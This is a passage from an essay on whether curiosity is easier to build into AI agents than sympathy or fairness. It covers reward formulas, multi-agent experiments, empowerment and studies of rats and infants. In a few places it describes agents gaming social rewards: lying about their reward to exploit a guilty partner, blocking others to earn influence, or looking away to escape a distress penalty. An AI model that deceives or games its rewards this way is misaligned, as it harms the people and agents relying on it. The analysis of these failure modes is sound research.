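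The choice of units is less obvious, but the formula doesn't specify how many degrees of error count as much as one kilogram. Suppose the temperature robot misjudges one room by 6 degrees Celsius and the weight of a box in another room by 8 kilograms. If it compares the raw numbers, it finds the box more interesting. If its thermometer used Fahrenheit, the same temperature error would be 10.8 degrees, and it would prefer the first room.

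Designers of game-playing agents handled the same difficulty by rescaling. For random network distillation, Burda and colleagues rescaled each part of the picture by its average and spread, cut off extreme values, and divided the reward by a running measure of its variation. They also had to choose how much future rewards should count. Giving more weight to distant game rewards greatly improved the results, but doing the same for curiosity rewards made the results worse.

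The design of the games may have helped curious agents most. Game designers usually give players new scenery and challenges as they improve, so seeking novelty is often a good way to play. In *Breakout*, hitting bricks produces increasingly complicated patterns, and losing the last life brings back the familiar wall. An agent that seeks unfamiliar patterns therefore scores points even though points are not its goal. Burda and colleagues offer this explanation themselves, and they also found some games, such as *Ice Hockey*, in which a curious agent could do worse than one pressing buttons at random.

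In 2026, Keller and colleagues found that the best method for rewarding exploration depended on the environment and on how the agent represented what it saw. They let agents explore for intrinsic reward alone, then tested whether the world models the agents had built were useful for tasks. In simulated bodies that sensed their own joints, several methods did as well as agents trained on the task. In Craftax, a survival game in which the player gathers materials and makes tools, the best method reached 51 per cent of the performance of task-trained agents. A simple prediction-error reward did surprisingly well in Craftax, while many rewards for visiting rare situations or for control gave no benefit there. Curiosity was the strongest family of methods overall.

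Robots need even more guidance. According to *PlayPolicy* (2026), curiosity rewards produce broad exploration but don't steer a robot hand towards the safe contact with objects needed for skilled handling, so the project trains on recordings of people playing. *ContactExplorer* (2026) keeps a novelty reward but defines novelty as a new combination of finger and object surface, because a reward for new distances between hand and object may never lead the robot to touch anything. In *Tactile Curiosity Drives Robot Interaction* (2026), a simulated robot learned to grasp objects with no task reward or demonstrations, but only after its designers gave errors in predicting touch a separate weight in the reward. Without that weight, touch had too little influence on the reward compared with everything else the robot was predicting.

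A useful curiosity reward takes more than one line to define, because its designer has to make several choices, almost all of them about sensors, units and surroundings. Someone building a sympathy reward would have to make those choices too, and would also have to find the agent's concept of a sad friend, which makes sympathy harder to build.

A curiosity reward can work with random features because it only measures the distance between two patterns, the prediction and the outcome. The features don't need labels. If the programmer trained the network again and every feature came to stand for something else, both patterns would change in the same way, and a large distance would still mean a surprise. The robot's learned concept of a sad friend has no label either, but a sympathy reward can't use distance alone. It must specify which pattern stands for sadness, and that sadness is bad. Curiosity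 therefore avoids the grounding problem even when it depends on concepts that the agent has learned for itself.

### Whether curiosity needs a push towards people

Rewarding learning progress steers an agent away from static but not towards anything in particular. Byrnes's worry about an AI that studies the shapes of clouds applies here just as much, because clouds have patterns that an agent can learn. He also imagines an AI that never looks outside and might spend eternity running Rule 110 internally, finding deeper and deeper patterns. Rule 110 is a short recipe for colouring a row of squares black or white according to their neighbours, and repeating it produces endlessly complicated designs.

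One of Schmidhuber's examples unintentionally illustrates the same point. A room contains red boxes, each with a new geometric pattern that the agent can easily learn, and blue boxes full of noise. The agent soon learns that the best policy is to open the next unopened red box. The example is an excellent illustration of how an agent that seeks learning progress avoids noise, but if the supply of red boxes never ran out, the agent would never do anything else.

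Game-playing agents have shown milder versions of this behaviour. After collecting all the points it had learned to get in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent trained with random network distillation would jump back and forth over a moving skull or step on and off a disappearing bridge. Burda and colleagues suggest that these moments kept earning a novelty reward because they are dangerous and hard to reach, so the agent had seen few of them.

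Byrnes's suggested remedy, a drive to attend to people and their language, might be needed only early in training. The simplest version would multiply the curiosity reward whenever a classifier detected speech:

reward = learning progress × 3 if there is speech, × 1 if not

If the agent could make progress of 0.2 by watching clouds and 0.1 by listening to a conversation, it would earn 0.2 from the clouds and 0.3 from the conversation, so it would listen. The robot designers did something similar when they gave touch extra weight.

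This is a simple classifier rather than a social drive as defined here, because the reward doesn't depend on how anyone feels or what they think of the agent. If the agent learned the same amount from each, it would get the same reward from a radio as from a person, from a compliment as from an insult, and from watching someone laugh as from watching them cry. The agent might come to understand people very well and still have no wish to help them.

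An engineer who added a speech detector would have something like the crude detectors at the start of Byrnes's sympathy circuit, but nobody yet knows how to build the rest of the circuit.

The classifier may not be necessary. People are hard to predict at first, and an observer can go on learning about them for years, so a reward for learning progress might lead an agent to them anyway. Designers can also choose surroundings in which there is little else to study, much as training on human text does for a language model. *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (Tinker, Doya and Tani, 2025) gives a partial example. It describes a simulated robot with a curiosity reward that learned to act on a tutor's commands, observing the tutor's voice as well as what it saw and touched. But the robot also received an external reward and had a tutor to listen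 to from the beginning, so the experiment can't show whether curiosity would have led it to language if there had been many other things to explore.

A social drive could turn out to be necessary for useful curiosity. When a child learning to speak talks to people, they answer, and their pleasure or annoyance may be part of what keeps her trying. If an artificial learner made little progress with language unless it wanted people's approval, the formula for curiosity would still contain no social term, but curiosity would need a social drive to be useful around people.

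An experiment could test this by putting agents that start with no knowledge into worlds not designed as games. Each world would contain talking people or realistic stand-ins, a random screen and an endless but useless source of patterns. The features, units and weights would have to stay the same in every world so that the designers couldn't adapt the reward to each one. One group of agents would be rewarded only for learning progress, another would also have the speech classifier, and a third would have a reward for approval as well. The researchers would measure how well each group understood what people said and how quickly it learned new tasks.

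If learning progress alone were enough, Byrnes's claim about curiosity would hold in its strongest form. If the agents needed the classifier, curiosity would still be much easier to build than sympathy. But if only the agents that wanted approval learned to understand people, an engineer would have to solve the grounding problem before building a usefully curious machine.

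## Whether fairness and care can be written as simple objectives

Unlike a curiosity reward, a reward for fairness or care needs information about others, and Byrnes expects that to make it hard to write. Yet researchers have published several social rewards that are about as short as a curiosity formula. Whether these are evidence against his view depends on what the designers told each agent about the others and what the agent had to find out for itself.

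### A formula for fairness

In the coin game, an agent lost a point for every coin of difference between its share and the other player's. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published a more general rule in 1999. It works for any number of players and gives separate weights to being behind and being ahead. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, restate it in a form equivalent to

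Uᵢ = rᵢ − a/(N − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − b/(N − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

Here rᵢ is the player's own payoff, N is the number of players, and each sum runs over all the other players. The term max(x, 0) equals x if x is positive and zero otherwise, so the first sum counts only players with higher payoffs and the second only players with lower ones. The weight a roughly represents envy, and b roughly represents guilt.

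Suppose three players get 10, 4 and 4. The first player is 6 ahead of each of the others, so its utility is

10 − b/2 × (6 + 6) = 10 − 6b

If the players split the same 18 points equally, each gets 6 and nothing is subtracted. The first player therefore prefers the equal split when 10 − 6b is less than 6, that is, when b is greater than 2/3. With a smaller b, guilt lowers the player's reward, but it still prefers the split that gives it 10.

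A player with 4 is 6 behind one player and level with the other, so its utility is

4 − a/2 × (6 + 0) = 4 − 3a

Envy can make it worth losing points to hurt the leader. Suppose this player can give up 1 point to take 6 from the first player, which leaves 4, 3 and 4. Its utility becomes 3 − a, which is higher than the original 4 − 3a whenever a is greater than 1/2. The group's total falls from 18 points to 11.

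### Cleanup and Harvest

Hughes and colleagues tested whether this rule would help agents, programs that learn by trial and error. They put five agents into each of two simple video games in which every apple was worth one point. In Cleanup, apples grow in a field only if some agent leaves it to clear waste from a river, but each agent scores more by staying in the field. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when there are more apples nearby, and never grow back in a patch that the agents have stripped. In both games, an agent can also give up 1 point to fine another agent 50.

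The original formula assumes that everyone is paid at the same moment. In a game, one agent may eat an apple now and another a few seconds later, and a comparison at either moment would make them look unequal. Hughes and colleagues therefore compared running totals that fade with time:

running total = fading factor × previous running total + new reward

Their best results came with a = 5 and b = 0.05. That value of b looks far too small after the three-player example, but the penalty now repeats on every step until the total has faded. If the fading factor is 0.95 and the other agents have nothing, the penalties for eating one apple add up to

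0.05 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + …) = 0.05 × 20 = 1

which cancels out the apple.

| Game | Guilt (dislike of being ahead) | Envy (dislike of being behind) |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | Large improvement when all five agents had it | No improvement |
| Harvest | Small improvement when all five agents had it | Large improvement, even when only one agent in five had it |

The same learning program without either term did badly in both games. In Cleanup, an agent that dislikes being ahead soon learns that clearing waste is the quickest way to close the gap, because it produces apples for the others. In the groups of five guilty agents, two regularly did the cleaning. In Harvest, the group needs restraint, and a single envious agent could enforce it by fining whoever ate too much, but the group lost a great deal of its reward to fines. Guilt wasted less reward, but guilty agents were easy to exploit,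 so it worked only if nearly everyone had it.

Hughes and colleagues think the inequality penalty works as an early warning. Stripping a patch of apples hurts the group much later, so a simple learner has trouble connecting the harm to its own actions, but the resulting inequality appears at once. When they delayed the penalty, its benefit disappeared.

In a separate game with two rooms, the agents behaved fairly even when they gained nothing by it. Guilty agents pressed a button that gave away their own apples, which could only lower their score. Envious agents pressed a button that destroyed a richer neighbour's apples. These were small programs by present standards, but they show that a one-line rule can make an agent lower its own score for the sake of equality.

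It was one line because the software showed each agent the running totals of all five players on every step. No agent had to notice that the others existed, or work out whether they had eaten and how much an apple was worth to them. The grounding problem never arose, because the programmers knew exactly where each player's reward was stored.

Fairness may still need less help than empathy, because it can depend on what others have rather than how they feel. Apples in a basket are visible, so a designer could write a crude apple counter, like the speech detector that might steer curiosity towards people, and base the penalty on its count. That would be enough to divide apples, but not an inheritance in which one sister wants the piano and the other wants to sell it.

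### Influence without welfare

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, objected that agents outside a game may not be able to see one another's rewards. They tried a social reward that doesn't use them. An agent earns it by changing what others do:

reward = Σ p(action | what I did) × log [p(action | what I did) / p(action)]

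The sum covers everything the other agent might do next. The first probability takes into account what the influencer has just done, and p(action) is the average over everything the influencer might have done instead. Suppose a second agent goes north with probability 0.8 if the first agent moves and 0.2 if it stays put, and the first agent does each half the time. The average is 0.5, so by moving, the first agent earns

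0.8 × log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.19

If the second agent paid no attention, the probabilities would be equal and the reward would be zero.

In the first version, each influencer could read the other agents' decision rules directly. In the last version, it had to learn to predict their actions by watching them. Both versions raised the group's score in Cleanup and Harvest, and the last version beat the best scores that Hughes and colleagues had reported, without using information about anyone's reward. In one Cleanup game, an influencer learned to move only when it was going after an apple, so a neighbour could tell from its movements that there was an apple the neighbour couldn't see.

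This influence reward is a short social formula that an agent can compute from its own predictions, but it isn't a social drive as defined here, because it depends on what others do and not on whether they are any better off. It therefore leaves out the part that makes social drives difficult, and isn't a counterexample to Byrnes's view. An agent that blocked the only bridge would change everyone's plans and earn a large reward. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that influence can be uncooperative and that the good results may depend on the game.

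Influence did have to be helpful in one setting, even without a reward for caring about others. When agents could send each other messages, the listeners were rewarded only for collecting apples, so they had no reason to act on a message that didn't help them find any. Agents that were influenced more also tended to collect more reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest.

### Sharing a partner's hunger

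Another approach links one agent's bodily needs to another's. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, gave simulated agents an energy level to keep close to a target. An agent earns reward whenever its total need falls, and for some agents the total included the partner's need at half weight:

need = own need + 0.5 × partner's need

In one of their games, need is the square of the distance from the target, and a piece of food reduces the distance by 0.1. If an agent is 0.2 short of energy and its partner is 0.6 short, the total need is 0.2² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.22, with the partner's need counted at half weight. Eating the food would lower the total to 0.19, and passing it to the partner would lower it to 0.165, so the linked agent passes it. An agent that counted only its own need would gain from eating and get nothing for passing.

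Yoshida and Man also separated knowing about the partner's need from sharing it. Some agents could see the partner's energy level, some had the link, some had both and some had neither. Agents that could only see the need never learned to help. Agents with only the link gave food more or less indiscriminately, and agents with both gave it mostly when the partner was hungry.

That seems to support Byrnes against Millidge, since the agents with selfish rewards learned about their partners' hunger and did nothing about it. But Millidge's argument depends on a world model in which an agent's own energy and its partner's overlap, and the programmers had kept them apart from the start by giving each agent the two as separate numbers.

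*Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation* (Sanyal, 2026) uses a smaller program, which makes the mechanism easier to inspect. An agent with food can eat it or pass it to a partner, and it switches from eating to passing when the weight on the partner's need reaches about 0.91. In a longer task, the agent has to fetch food from one end of a corridor and carry it to a partner at the other. Linking the agent to the partner's need raised the partner's final energy from 0.02 to 0.27 and lowered the agent's from 0.745 to 0.605. The agent stopped helping when Sanyal cut the link or gave it a wrong figure for the partner's energy. When staying alive used up energy faster, no weight Sanyal tried was enough to rescue the partner in the time available.

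Sanyal points out that the agent never scores its partner's welfare separately. It acts only to improve its own condition, which the partner's hunger has made worse. This is closer to being moved by someone's distress than a bonus for good deeds would be. But the program still needs a number for the partner's hunger, as it would with a bonus, and the simulator provides it.

Only the last experiment by Yoshida and Man hid the partner's energy level from the helper. Each agent had an "expression", a list of five numbers that a fixed network produced from its energy level, and the helper could see its partner's expression. The helper knew its own expression and energy, so it learned to infer its energy from its expression, then applied the same decoder to its partner. The table gives the average number of steps for which both agents survived in one of the games.

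| What the helper had | With a trained decoder | With an untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Sight of the partner's expression, no link | 342–356 | 295–368 |
| Link only | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Link and sight of the expression or decoded need | 2,625–2,812 | 1,125–1,182 |

This is much closer to what Byrnes thinks human brains do, which is to learn what a feeling is like from one's own body and then use that to interpret Zoe's clenched jaw. It also shows that an agent can infer another's need without labelled examples. But the results vary a lot between runs, and the pair survived far longer with an untrained decoder, whose readings were more or less arbitrary, than with no link at all. Yoshida and Man don't know why. Long survival in this game is therefore weak evidence that the helper read its partner correctly.

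The designers had also given both agents the same expression network. Animals of one species may share something similar, but a robot and a person don't. A robot that learned from its own body that a red light means an empty battery would not know from this what a red face means. The helper also didn't have to discover that it had a partner or find the partner's face in a picture.

### Care as giving others more options

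The rewards for fairness and shared hunger both need to know how well another agent is doing. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, tried to avoid this by rewarding a helper for giving another agent more choice. Whatever the other agent wants, it will probably do better with more places to go. The simplest version is

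reward = number of situations the other agent could be in after n moves

The helper is rewarded according to how many squares another agent can reach, so it gets a higher reward for opening a door if that increases the number from 4 to 10. In one test, only the helper could work the switch, and the door stayed open only while the helper stood there. The helper held the door open, which let the other agent reach an apple that the helper had no information about. Franzmeyer and colleagues report that such helpers did about as well as agents trained directly on the other agent's reward, and sometimes better.

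The helper needed only to watch how the other agent moved. That makes this the best case for a short formula for care, although it still took some adjustment. The situation includes the helper's own position, so a naive version would pay the helper for wandering about. Franzmeyer and colleagues corrected for this by measuring the other agent's variety with the helper's actions held fixed. They also used a version that counts likely situations for more than unlikely ones:

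choice = −Σ p × log p

where p is the chance that the other agent ends up in each situation. Four equally likely places give 2 bits of choice and eight give 3. But someone who always walks straight to the library gives 0, however many doors are open, because there is only one place she is likely to be. The formula measures how varied her behaviour is, and that is not quite the same as how free she is.

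Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, built a much larger argument on this idea in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*. "Empowerment" is a technical measure of how much an agent's actions can affect its future. Of two people in locked rooms, the one with a key has more of it. Cannell argues as follows:

1. Health, money, knowledge and allies help with nearly any long-term goal, so agents with very different goals will all seek empowerment.
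2. A capable AI will therefore need some way to estimate empowerment, and it will also have models of itself and of other people.
3. A selfish AI applies the estimate to itself. An altruistic AI applies the same estimate to others.
4. The two designs are nearly identical, so anyone who can build the first is close to being able to build the second.

The AI would not need a detailed list of human values, which may change anyway. Cannell also derives curiosity from empowerment, because an agent that understands the world can control more of it. In his view, curiosity and care come from the same formula and differ only in whose empowerment it measures. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) likewise treats selfishness and altruism as a choice of whose empowerment to maximise.

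In the discussion under the essay, Byrnes doubted that an AI would learn a usable concept of empowerment from everyday examples. He himself can't think how he would spend a trillion dollars to empower a pet turtle. Cannell answered that he meant a built-in objective, not a learned concept. But the AI would still need a way to identify people in its world model, and Byrnes wanted to see exactly how that would work. Cannell agreed that the problem is fundamental and said that a selfish AI has it too, since it must identify itself. That is true of an AI that models itself as one object among many, but every program has direct access to its own actions, which it lacks for a person's.

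The drive would also share the weakness Byrnes sees in Sympathy Reward, because an AI could look away from a helpless person instead of helping. He doubts that people would like the result even if the drive worked. An AI that wants you to have as many options as possible wants you to save money and never spend it. It might even prefer you to become the kind of person who cares only about power. Cannell suggested having the AI maximise people's empowerment at a fixed date, such as 2048, so that how they used it afterwards wouldn't affect the AI's objective. Byrnes accepted that this would solve the spending problem. For shorter-term wishes, Cannell would have the AI learn what people value, which explains the "almost" in his title. This addition is sensible, but it brings back the learned human concepts that the formula was supposed to make unnecessary.

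A helper can make mistakes even in a very simple world. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* describes a helper, trained by Franzmeyer and colleagues to look only a few moves ahead, that blocked a tunnel and kept the other agent from a large reward at the far end. The tunnel had few exits, so entering it appeared to reduce the other agent's options. Helpers that looked further ahead got out of the way.

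All of these helpers had one agent to help. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) added a bystander. The assistant could move boxes around a grid and was rewarded for increasing one user's control over where she ended up. Compared with an assistant that acted at random, it reduced the bystander's control in between 27 and 96 per cent of the layouts, depending on what the assistant could do and the rules of the grid. Boxes moved out of the user's way often blocked the bystander. The rate also depended heavily on the assistant's objective, even in the same layouts, and a more capable assistant didn't always harm the bystander more often.

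So a formula for caring about one person doesn't produce fairness. Someone has to decide who counts and by how much. The weights a and b set this in the apple games, while the designers of the box world and the door experiments decided it before training began.

| Reward | What the designers supplied | What the agent worked out |
|---|---|---|
| Inequity aversion | Every player's running total of reward | Nothing about the others' welfare |
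| Social influence, last version | Sight of the others' actions | How its own actions change theirs |
| Shared need | The partner's energy level | Nothing about the partner's welfare |
| Shared need with expressions | The partner's expression, produced the same way as its own | The partner's energy level |
| More options | Which agent to help, and sight of its movements | How much choice that agent has |

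### When agents can report their rewards

If two programs each store their reward as a number, they could send each other that number, so neither's welfare would be hidden from the other. The apple games would then be a realistic model. Cannell suggests that AIs could also share whole world models, or use cryptography to prove to each other what they are trying to achieve. Fairness might then be nearly as easy to build as curiosity, but only among machines, because people have no stored reward to send. A group of AIs could share things out evenly among themselves and have no such drive towards people.

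The reply works well for a team of identical agents under one owner, but less well for agents from different developers, because their rewards have no common unit. Suppose one cleaning robot gets 1 point for each room and another gets 100. After five rooms each, the second appears to be 495 points ahead. Multiplying all of a robot's rewards by 100 doesn't change which plan is best for it, so we can't tell from its behaviour how to convert its points into another robot's. Many AI systems also have no reward to report once their training is over, and a reward that does exist may be private, as Hughes and colleagues mention.

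Agents may also have a reason to lie. Two players might have 6 points each, and one might have a guilt weight of 0.8. If the other falsely reports having 0, the guilty player calculates its utility as 6 − 0.8 × 6 = 1.2. Giving away 3 points raises the calculated utility to 3, because the player believes they now have 3 each. The gift actually leaves it with 3 points and the liar with 9. Any guilt weight above 1/2 would lead to the same gift.

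Jaques and colleagues noticed that their agents had no incentive to send false messages, because they met repeatedly and a liar would lose its influence. They warned that this might not hold for agents that meet only once. Repeated meetings also help less when the messages are reports of welfare. A listener that follows a false tip about apples finds none and learns to ignore the sender. But when a guilty agent gives to a liar, its guilt eases immediately, because the next report it receives shows that the gap has closed. Unless the agent can check some other way, it never learns that giving was a mistake.

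Cryptography could prove that a number came from a particular reward function, but not that the function measures anything worth caring about. For example, a developer could give its agents a reward function that starts at minus a million, and every report they sent would still be genuine.

The agent that receives the signal can manipulate it too. In their last experiment, Jaques and colleagues gave the influence reward only when the other agent was in view, and they realised that this might encourage agents to stay close together. A penalty for visible distress would encourage agents to move apart, because an agent could end the penalty by walking away. In the experiments by Yoshida and Man, the hungry partners were always visible, so their helpers could not escape the penalty this way.

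### A test with nothing supplied

A fair test would give a helper the kind of information a curious agent gets, such as a camera image, and no readings of anyone's reward or energy. The designers would have to write the social reward before training and keep it the same in every world. The helper would live among several kinds of agent with different bodies and different ways of showing need, including some that looked worst when they were doing well. Some agents would exaggerate their needs. The helper could leave the room or look away, and it would have to give up something to help and never get it back.

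The researchers, but not the helper, would know how each agent was actually doing. They would measure whether help went to the agents that needed it, whether the helper returned to an agent it had left behind a closed door, and whether it learned to discount the exaggerators. They would then introduce a new kind of agent and see how the helper treated it. A second group of helpers would get the true readings, to show how much of any failure came from missing information.

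If one short rule worked for agents unlike the helper, Byrnes would be wrong that social drives need special machinery. If the rule worked only for agents built like the helper, Yoshida and Man's method might give AIs some concern for one another but little for people. If only the helpers with the true readings succeeded, the short formulas for fairness and care would depend on a separate solution to the grounding problem.

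## Whether humans and other animals show the same difference

Animals, like the helper in that test, can't directly read others' feelings, such as hunger or fear, yet rats sometimes help each other. Research on animals and children can therefore help check the biology behind Byrnes's argument. If he is right, curiosity should appear early and apply to almost any subject, while empathy and fairness should depend on mechanisms that evolved for social life.

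### Curiosity in infants and monkeys

Babies choose what to look at partly by how predictable it is. Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012), in *The Goldilocks Effect*, showed 7- and 8-month-olds animations in which a patterned box moved up and down, sometimes revealing a toy. The toy appeared often in some sequences and rarely in others, and each sequence ran until the baby looked away for a second. A statistical model kept count of what had happened so far and gave each new event a probability p. The event's surprise, in bits, was

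surprise = −log₂ p

so an event with a probability of 1/2 had a surprise of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/8 had a surprise of 3 bits. The babies were least likely to look away at about 1.25 bits, which is a probability of about 0.42. They looked away more when an event was almost certain or very unlikely. The effect was small, but it was larger in a second experiment, in which toys popped out of three boxes.

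A baby rewarded simply for prediction error would have looked longest at the most surprising events. Learning progress is a better fit, and a later experiment tested something close to it. Eight-month-olds watched a shape that kept reappearing in one of four corners of a screen, usually the same one. The researchers calculated how much each appearance changed a model's expectations. If the model starts with a probability of 25 per cent for each corner, and then moves to 40 per cent for one and 20 per cent for the others, the information gain is

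0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.25) + 3 × 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.25) ≈ 0.08 bits

Information gain was a better predictor than surprise of how long the babies looked. In *Individual Differences in Infants’ Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity* (2025), de Boer, Poli and colleagues tested 60 of these children again at three and a half. Those whose looking had followed information gain more closely tended to have higher IQs. This is a correlation, mostly among children of well-educated parents, so it doesn't show that curiosity made them more intelligent.

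These displays contained toys and shapes but no people, so at least some infant curiosity isn't about people. *Macaques preferentially attend to intermediately surprising information* reports that monkeys have the same preference for moderate surprise, and cites research in which macaques gave up some of their drink for information they couldn't use.

*The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* analyses an experiment of this kind. On each trial, a macaque would get a large or a small drink of water, and it chose a coloured target to look at before the drink came. One target always led to a symbol that revealed the size of the drink, and another to a meaningless symbol. The choice didn't affect the drink, but the monkeys strongly preferred the informative target.

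The monkeys may have wanted the information so they could enjoy looking forward to a large drink, rather than for its own sake. Suppose good news makes the wait 3 points better and bad news makes it 1 point worse. If both are equally likely, the informative target is worth (3 − 1)/2 = 1 point more than the uninformative one, even to a monkey with no curiosity. The experiments with infants are harder to explain this way, because the toys and shapes didn't signal a reward.

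Psychologists often explain human curiosity with George Loewenstein's information-gap theory, which *Navigating Knowledge* summarises. The theory holds that people become curious when they notice a gap in their knowledge, and that closing it is rewarding in itself. Someone with one word left in a crossword, for example, may find the blank harder to ignore than someone who hasn't started. The theory therefore gives curiosity something like the deficit that Robert White thought it lacked.

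Some people seem to enjoy learning more than they dislike not knowing, while others seem to dislike not knowing more. The John Templeton Foundation describes research it funded in which the second group was more likely to accept fake news. An engineer would have to choose which of these two kinds of curiosity to build. A penalty for uncertainty is as easy to write as a reward for learning, but an agent could escape the penalty by becoming confident of a wrong answer.

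### Curiosity about other people

Studies that use toys and shapes may give a misleading picture of human curiosity, because people want to know a lot about each other. They gossip about neighbours and follow the marriages of actors they will never meet.

Chimpanzees and young children also like to watch others interact. In *Chimpanzees and children are curious about social interactions*, Lewis, Ritov and colleagues (2025) let them open two boxes with a video playing in each. One video showed two members of their own species interacting, such as by playing, grooming or fighting, and the other showed one individual alone. Chimpanzees watched the interactions for 7.0 seconds on average and the solo videos for 4.2. Children aged four to six watched them for 14.0 and 9.7 seconds. In another experiment, one box held a video and the other gave out jackfruit seeds to chimpanzees or marbles to children.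 The children and the male chimpanzees gave up some of these rewards to watch the video.

Lewis and colleagues argue that this interest is useful because an animal that watches others learns which would make good partners and which are dangerous. But a general reward for learning progress could produce the same preference without a separate social drive. The researchers made the solo videos by editing out the second animal, and two chimpanzees give an observer more to learn about than one. A stricter test would compare the interactions with something equally complicated that isn't alive, such as an unfamiliar machine.

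People are also useful sources of information about other things. *Navigating Knowledge* notes that by 16 months, infants point at new objects to find out how they work, and older children ask questions. A child who points or asks seems to have some idea that the adult knows more than she does. Without that idea, she could still be curious about the object, but she would have to investigate it herself.

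Teaching can even reduce exploration. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Pedagogy*, Elizabeth Bonawitz and colleagues (2011) gave preschool children a toy with several functions, most of them not obvious. When an adult taught them to make it squeak, the children played with it for less time and discovered fewer of its other functions than children who saw the adult make it squeak by accident. This was reasonable, because an adult who knows a toy and is explaining how it works would normally show all its functions. A child who sees only one can infer that there is probably nothing else to find.

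Perhaps the children were just as curious as before but expected to learn less. An agent rewarded only for learning progress could behave the same way if it understood teachers. Social knowledge can therefore guide curiosity without being part of the drive.

### How concern for others could evolve

It is easy to see why evolution would favour an animal that learns about its surroundings. It is harder to see why a gene would spread if it made an animal give food away. The biologist William Hamilton published one answer in 1964. Relatives often carry copies of the same genes, so a gene for helping can spread if

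r × B > C

where C is the cost to the helper and B is the benefit to the recipient, both counted in expected offspring. The relatedness r is, roughly, the chance that the recipient inherited the same copy of a gene. It is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins.

Suppose a bird that shares its food can expect one fewer chick, and the bird it feeds can expect three more. If the recipient is a sister, the gain multiplied by relatedness is 1/2 × 3 = 1.5, which is more than the one chick lost, so a gene for sharing would spread. If the recipient is a cousin, it is only 1/8 × 3 = 0.375, and the gene would die out. This explanation of why animals help their relatives is called kin selection.

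The bird needs only a cue that usually picks out relatives, such as having grown up in the same nest. It doesn't have to do this calculation or know what a sister is.

Robert Trivers proposed reciprocal altruism in 1971 to explain help between unrelated animals. If an animal loses 1 unit of benefit by sharing and gains 3 when the favour is returned, sharing benefits it on average whenever the chance of return is more than 1/3. According to *Does Knowledge of the Partner's Need Affect Food Sharing*, repeated experiments have found that capuchin monkeys return shared food fairly reliably. The simplest form of reciprocity may not require an animal to remember who helped it. *Experience-dependent modulation of prosocial touch in mice* cites evidence that receiving help can make an individual more likely to help others as well as the original helper.

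Neither theory explains why an animal feels moved to help. *The Developmental Origins of the Social Brain* traces this to parental care. Birds and mammals that responded to their offspring's distress raised more young, so distress calls came to trigger care automatically. Perspective-taking and fuller empathy developed later from this response. The account is plausible and would explain why a crying baby is so hard to ignore, but it is difficult to test because fossils don't preserve evidence of what animals felt.

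### Rats that free trapped companions

Rats show some concern for others besides their offspring. *The Developmental Origins of the Social Brain* describes an experiment in which rats that had learned to press a lever for food held back when pressing it also gave a visible neighbour an electric shock. In a later experiment, rats learned to open a container in which a cagemate was trapped. When a second container held chocolate, they typically opened both and shared the chocolate.

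*Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience* (Ben-Ami Bartal, Rodgers and colleagues, 2014) examined which trapped rats a free rat would help. The free rats were all white Sprague-Dawleys, and the trapped rats were either the same strain or black-and-white Long-Evans rats. Each pair spent an hour together every day for 12 days, and only the free rat could open the trap's door. A free rat counted as having learned to help if it opened the door at least three times, including on two days in a row.

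| The free rat's history | Trapped rat | Free rats that learned to help |
|---|---|---|
| Lives with its own strain | Its cagemate | 6 of 8 |
| Lives with its own strain | Stranger of its own strain | 10 of 12 |
| Lives with a Long-Evans rat | Its cagemate | 5 of 7 |
| Has never met a Long-Evans rat | Long-Evans stranger | 4 of 16 |
| Once lived with a Long-Evans rat for about two weeks | Long-Evans stranger | 8 of 12 |
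| Grew up with Long-Evans rats from birth | Long-Evans stranger | 5 of 8 |
| Grew up with Long-Evans rats from birth | Stranger of its own strain | 1 of 8 |

The groups were small, but the rats helped strangers of any strain they had lived with and mostly ignored strains they hadn't, including their own. The one exception among the fostered rats had spent longer with pups of its own strain than any of the others had, long enough for its eyes to open.

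Wild rats usually live with relatives, so kin selection would favour this kind of cue. The genes don't need to specify what a relative looks like if the rat can learn it from its companions. In that respect the rats resemble the goslings in Byrnes's account.

The result seems to count against Millidge's view, which predicts more empathy for animals that resemble the observer. A fostered rat resembled the white stranger it ignored much more than the black-and-white one it freed, although it may not have known its own appearance. The fostered rats might also have been unable to recognize distress in an unfamiliar strain. That seems less likely because Ben-Ami Bartal and Kaufer found that the brains of rats that didn't help trapped strangers still responded to them in areas associated with empathy.

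It is still unclear why rats open the door. They may just want company. *Animal empathy reconsidered* (Newen, Griem and colleagues, 2026) cites one experiment in which rats stopped helping when they couldn't interact with the freed animal afterwards, and another in which they helped even without that contact. Curiosity could also play a part. *Rescue-like Behaviour in Mice is Mediated by Their Interest* attributes similar behaviour in mice to interest in the device, and in *Are There Multiple Motivators for Helping Behavior in Rats?* rats kept opening the container when it was empty.

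Interest in the door can't be the whole explanation, because the door was the same for every strain. In *Female rats release a trapped cagemate* (Blystad, Andersen and Johansen, 2019), rats also opened the door faster and more often when a cagemate was inside than when nobody was. A wish for company is harder to rule out, because a rat might prefer the company of familiar strains.

Some evidence suggests that the helper's own feelings matter. *Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats* (Ben-Ami Bartal, Shan and colleagues, 2016) reports that rats helped less after receiving a drug that reduces anxiety. This fits the idea that a trapped rat's distress upsets the helper, who gets relief by opening the door. Newen and colleagues conclude that rats have a form of empathy, but not the full human kind, which also includes understanding what someone believes and wants. If they are right,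 an animal can be moved by another's distress without a sophisticated model of the other's mind.

### Whether animals object to unequal rewards

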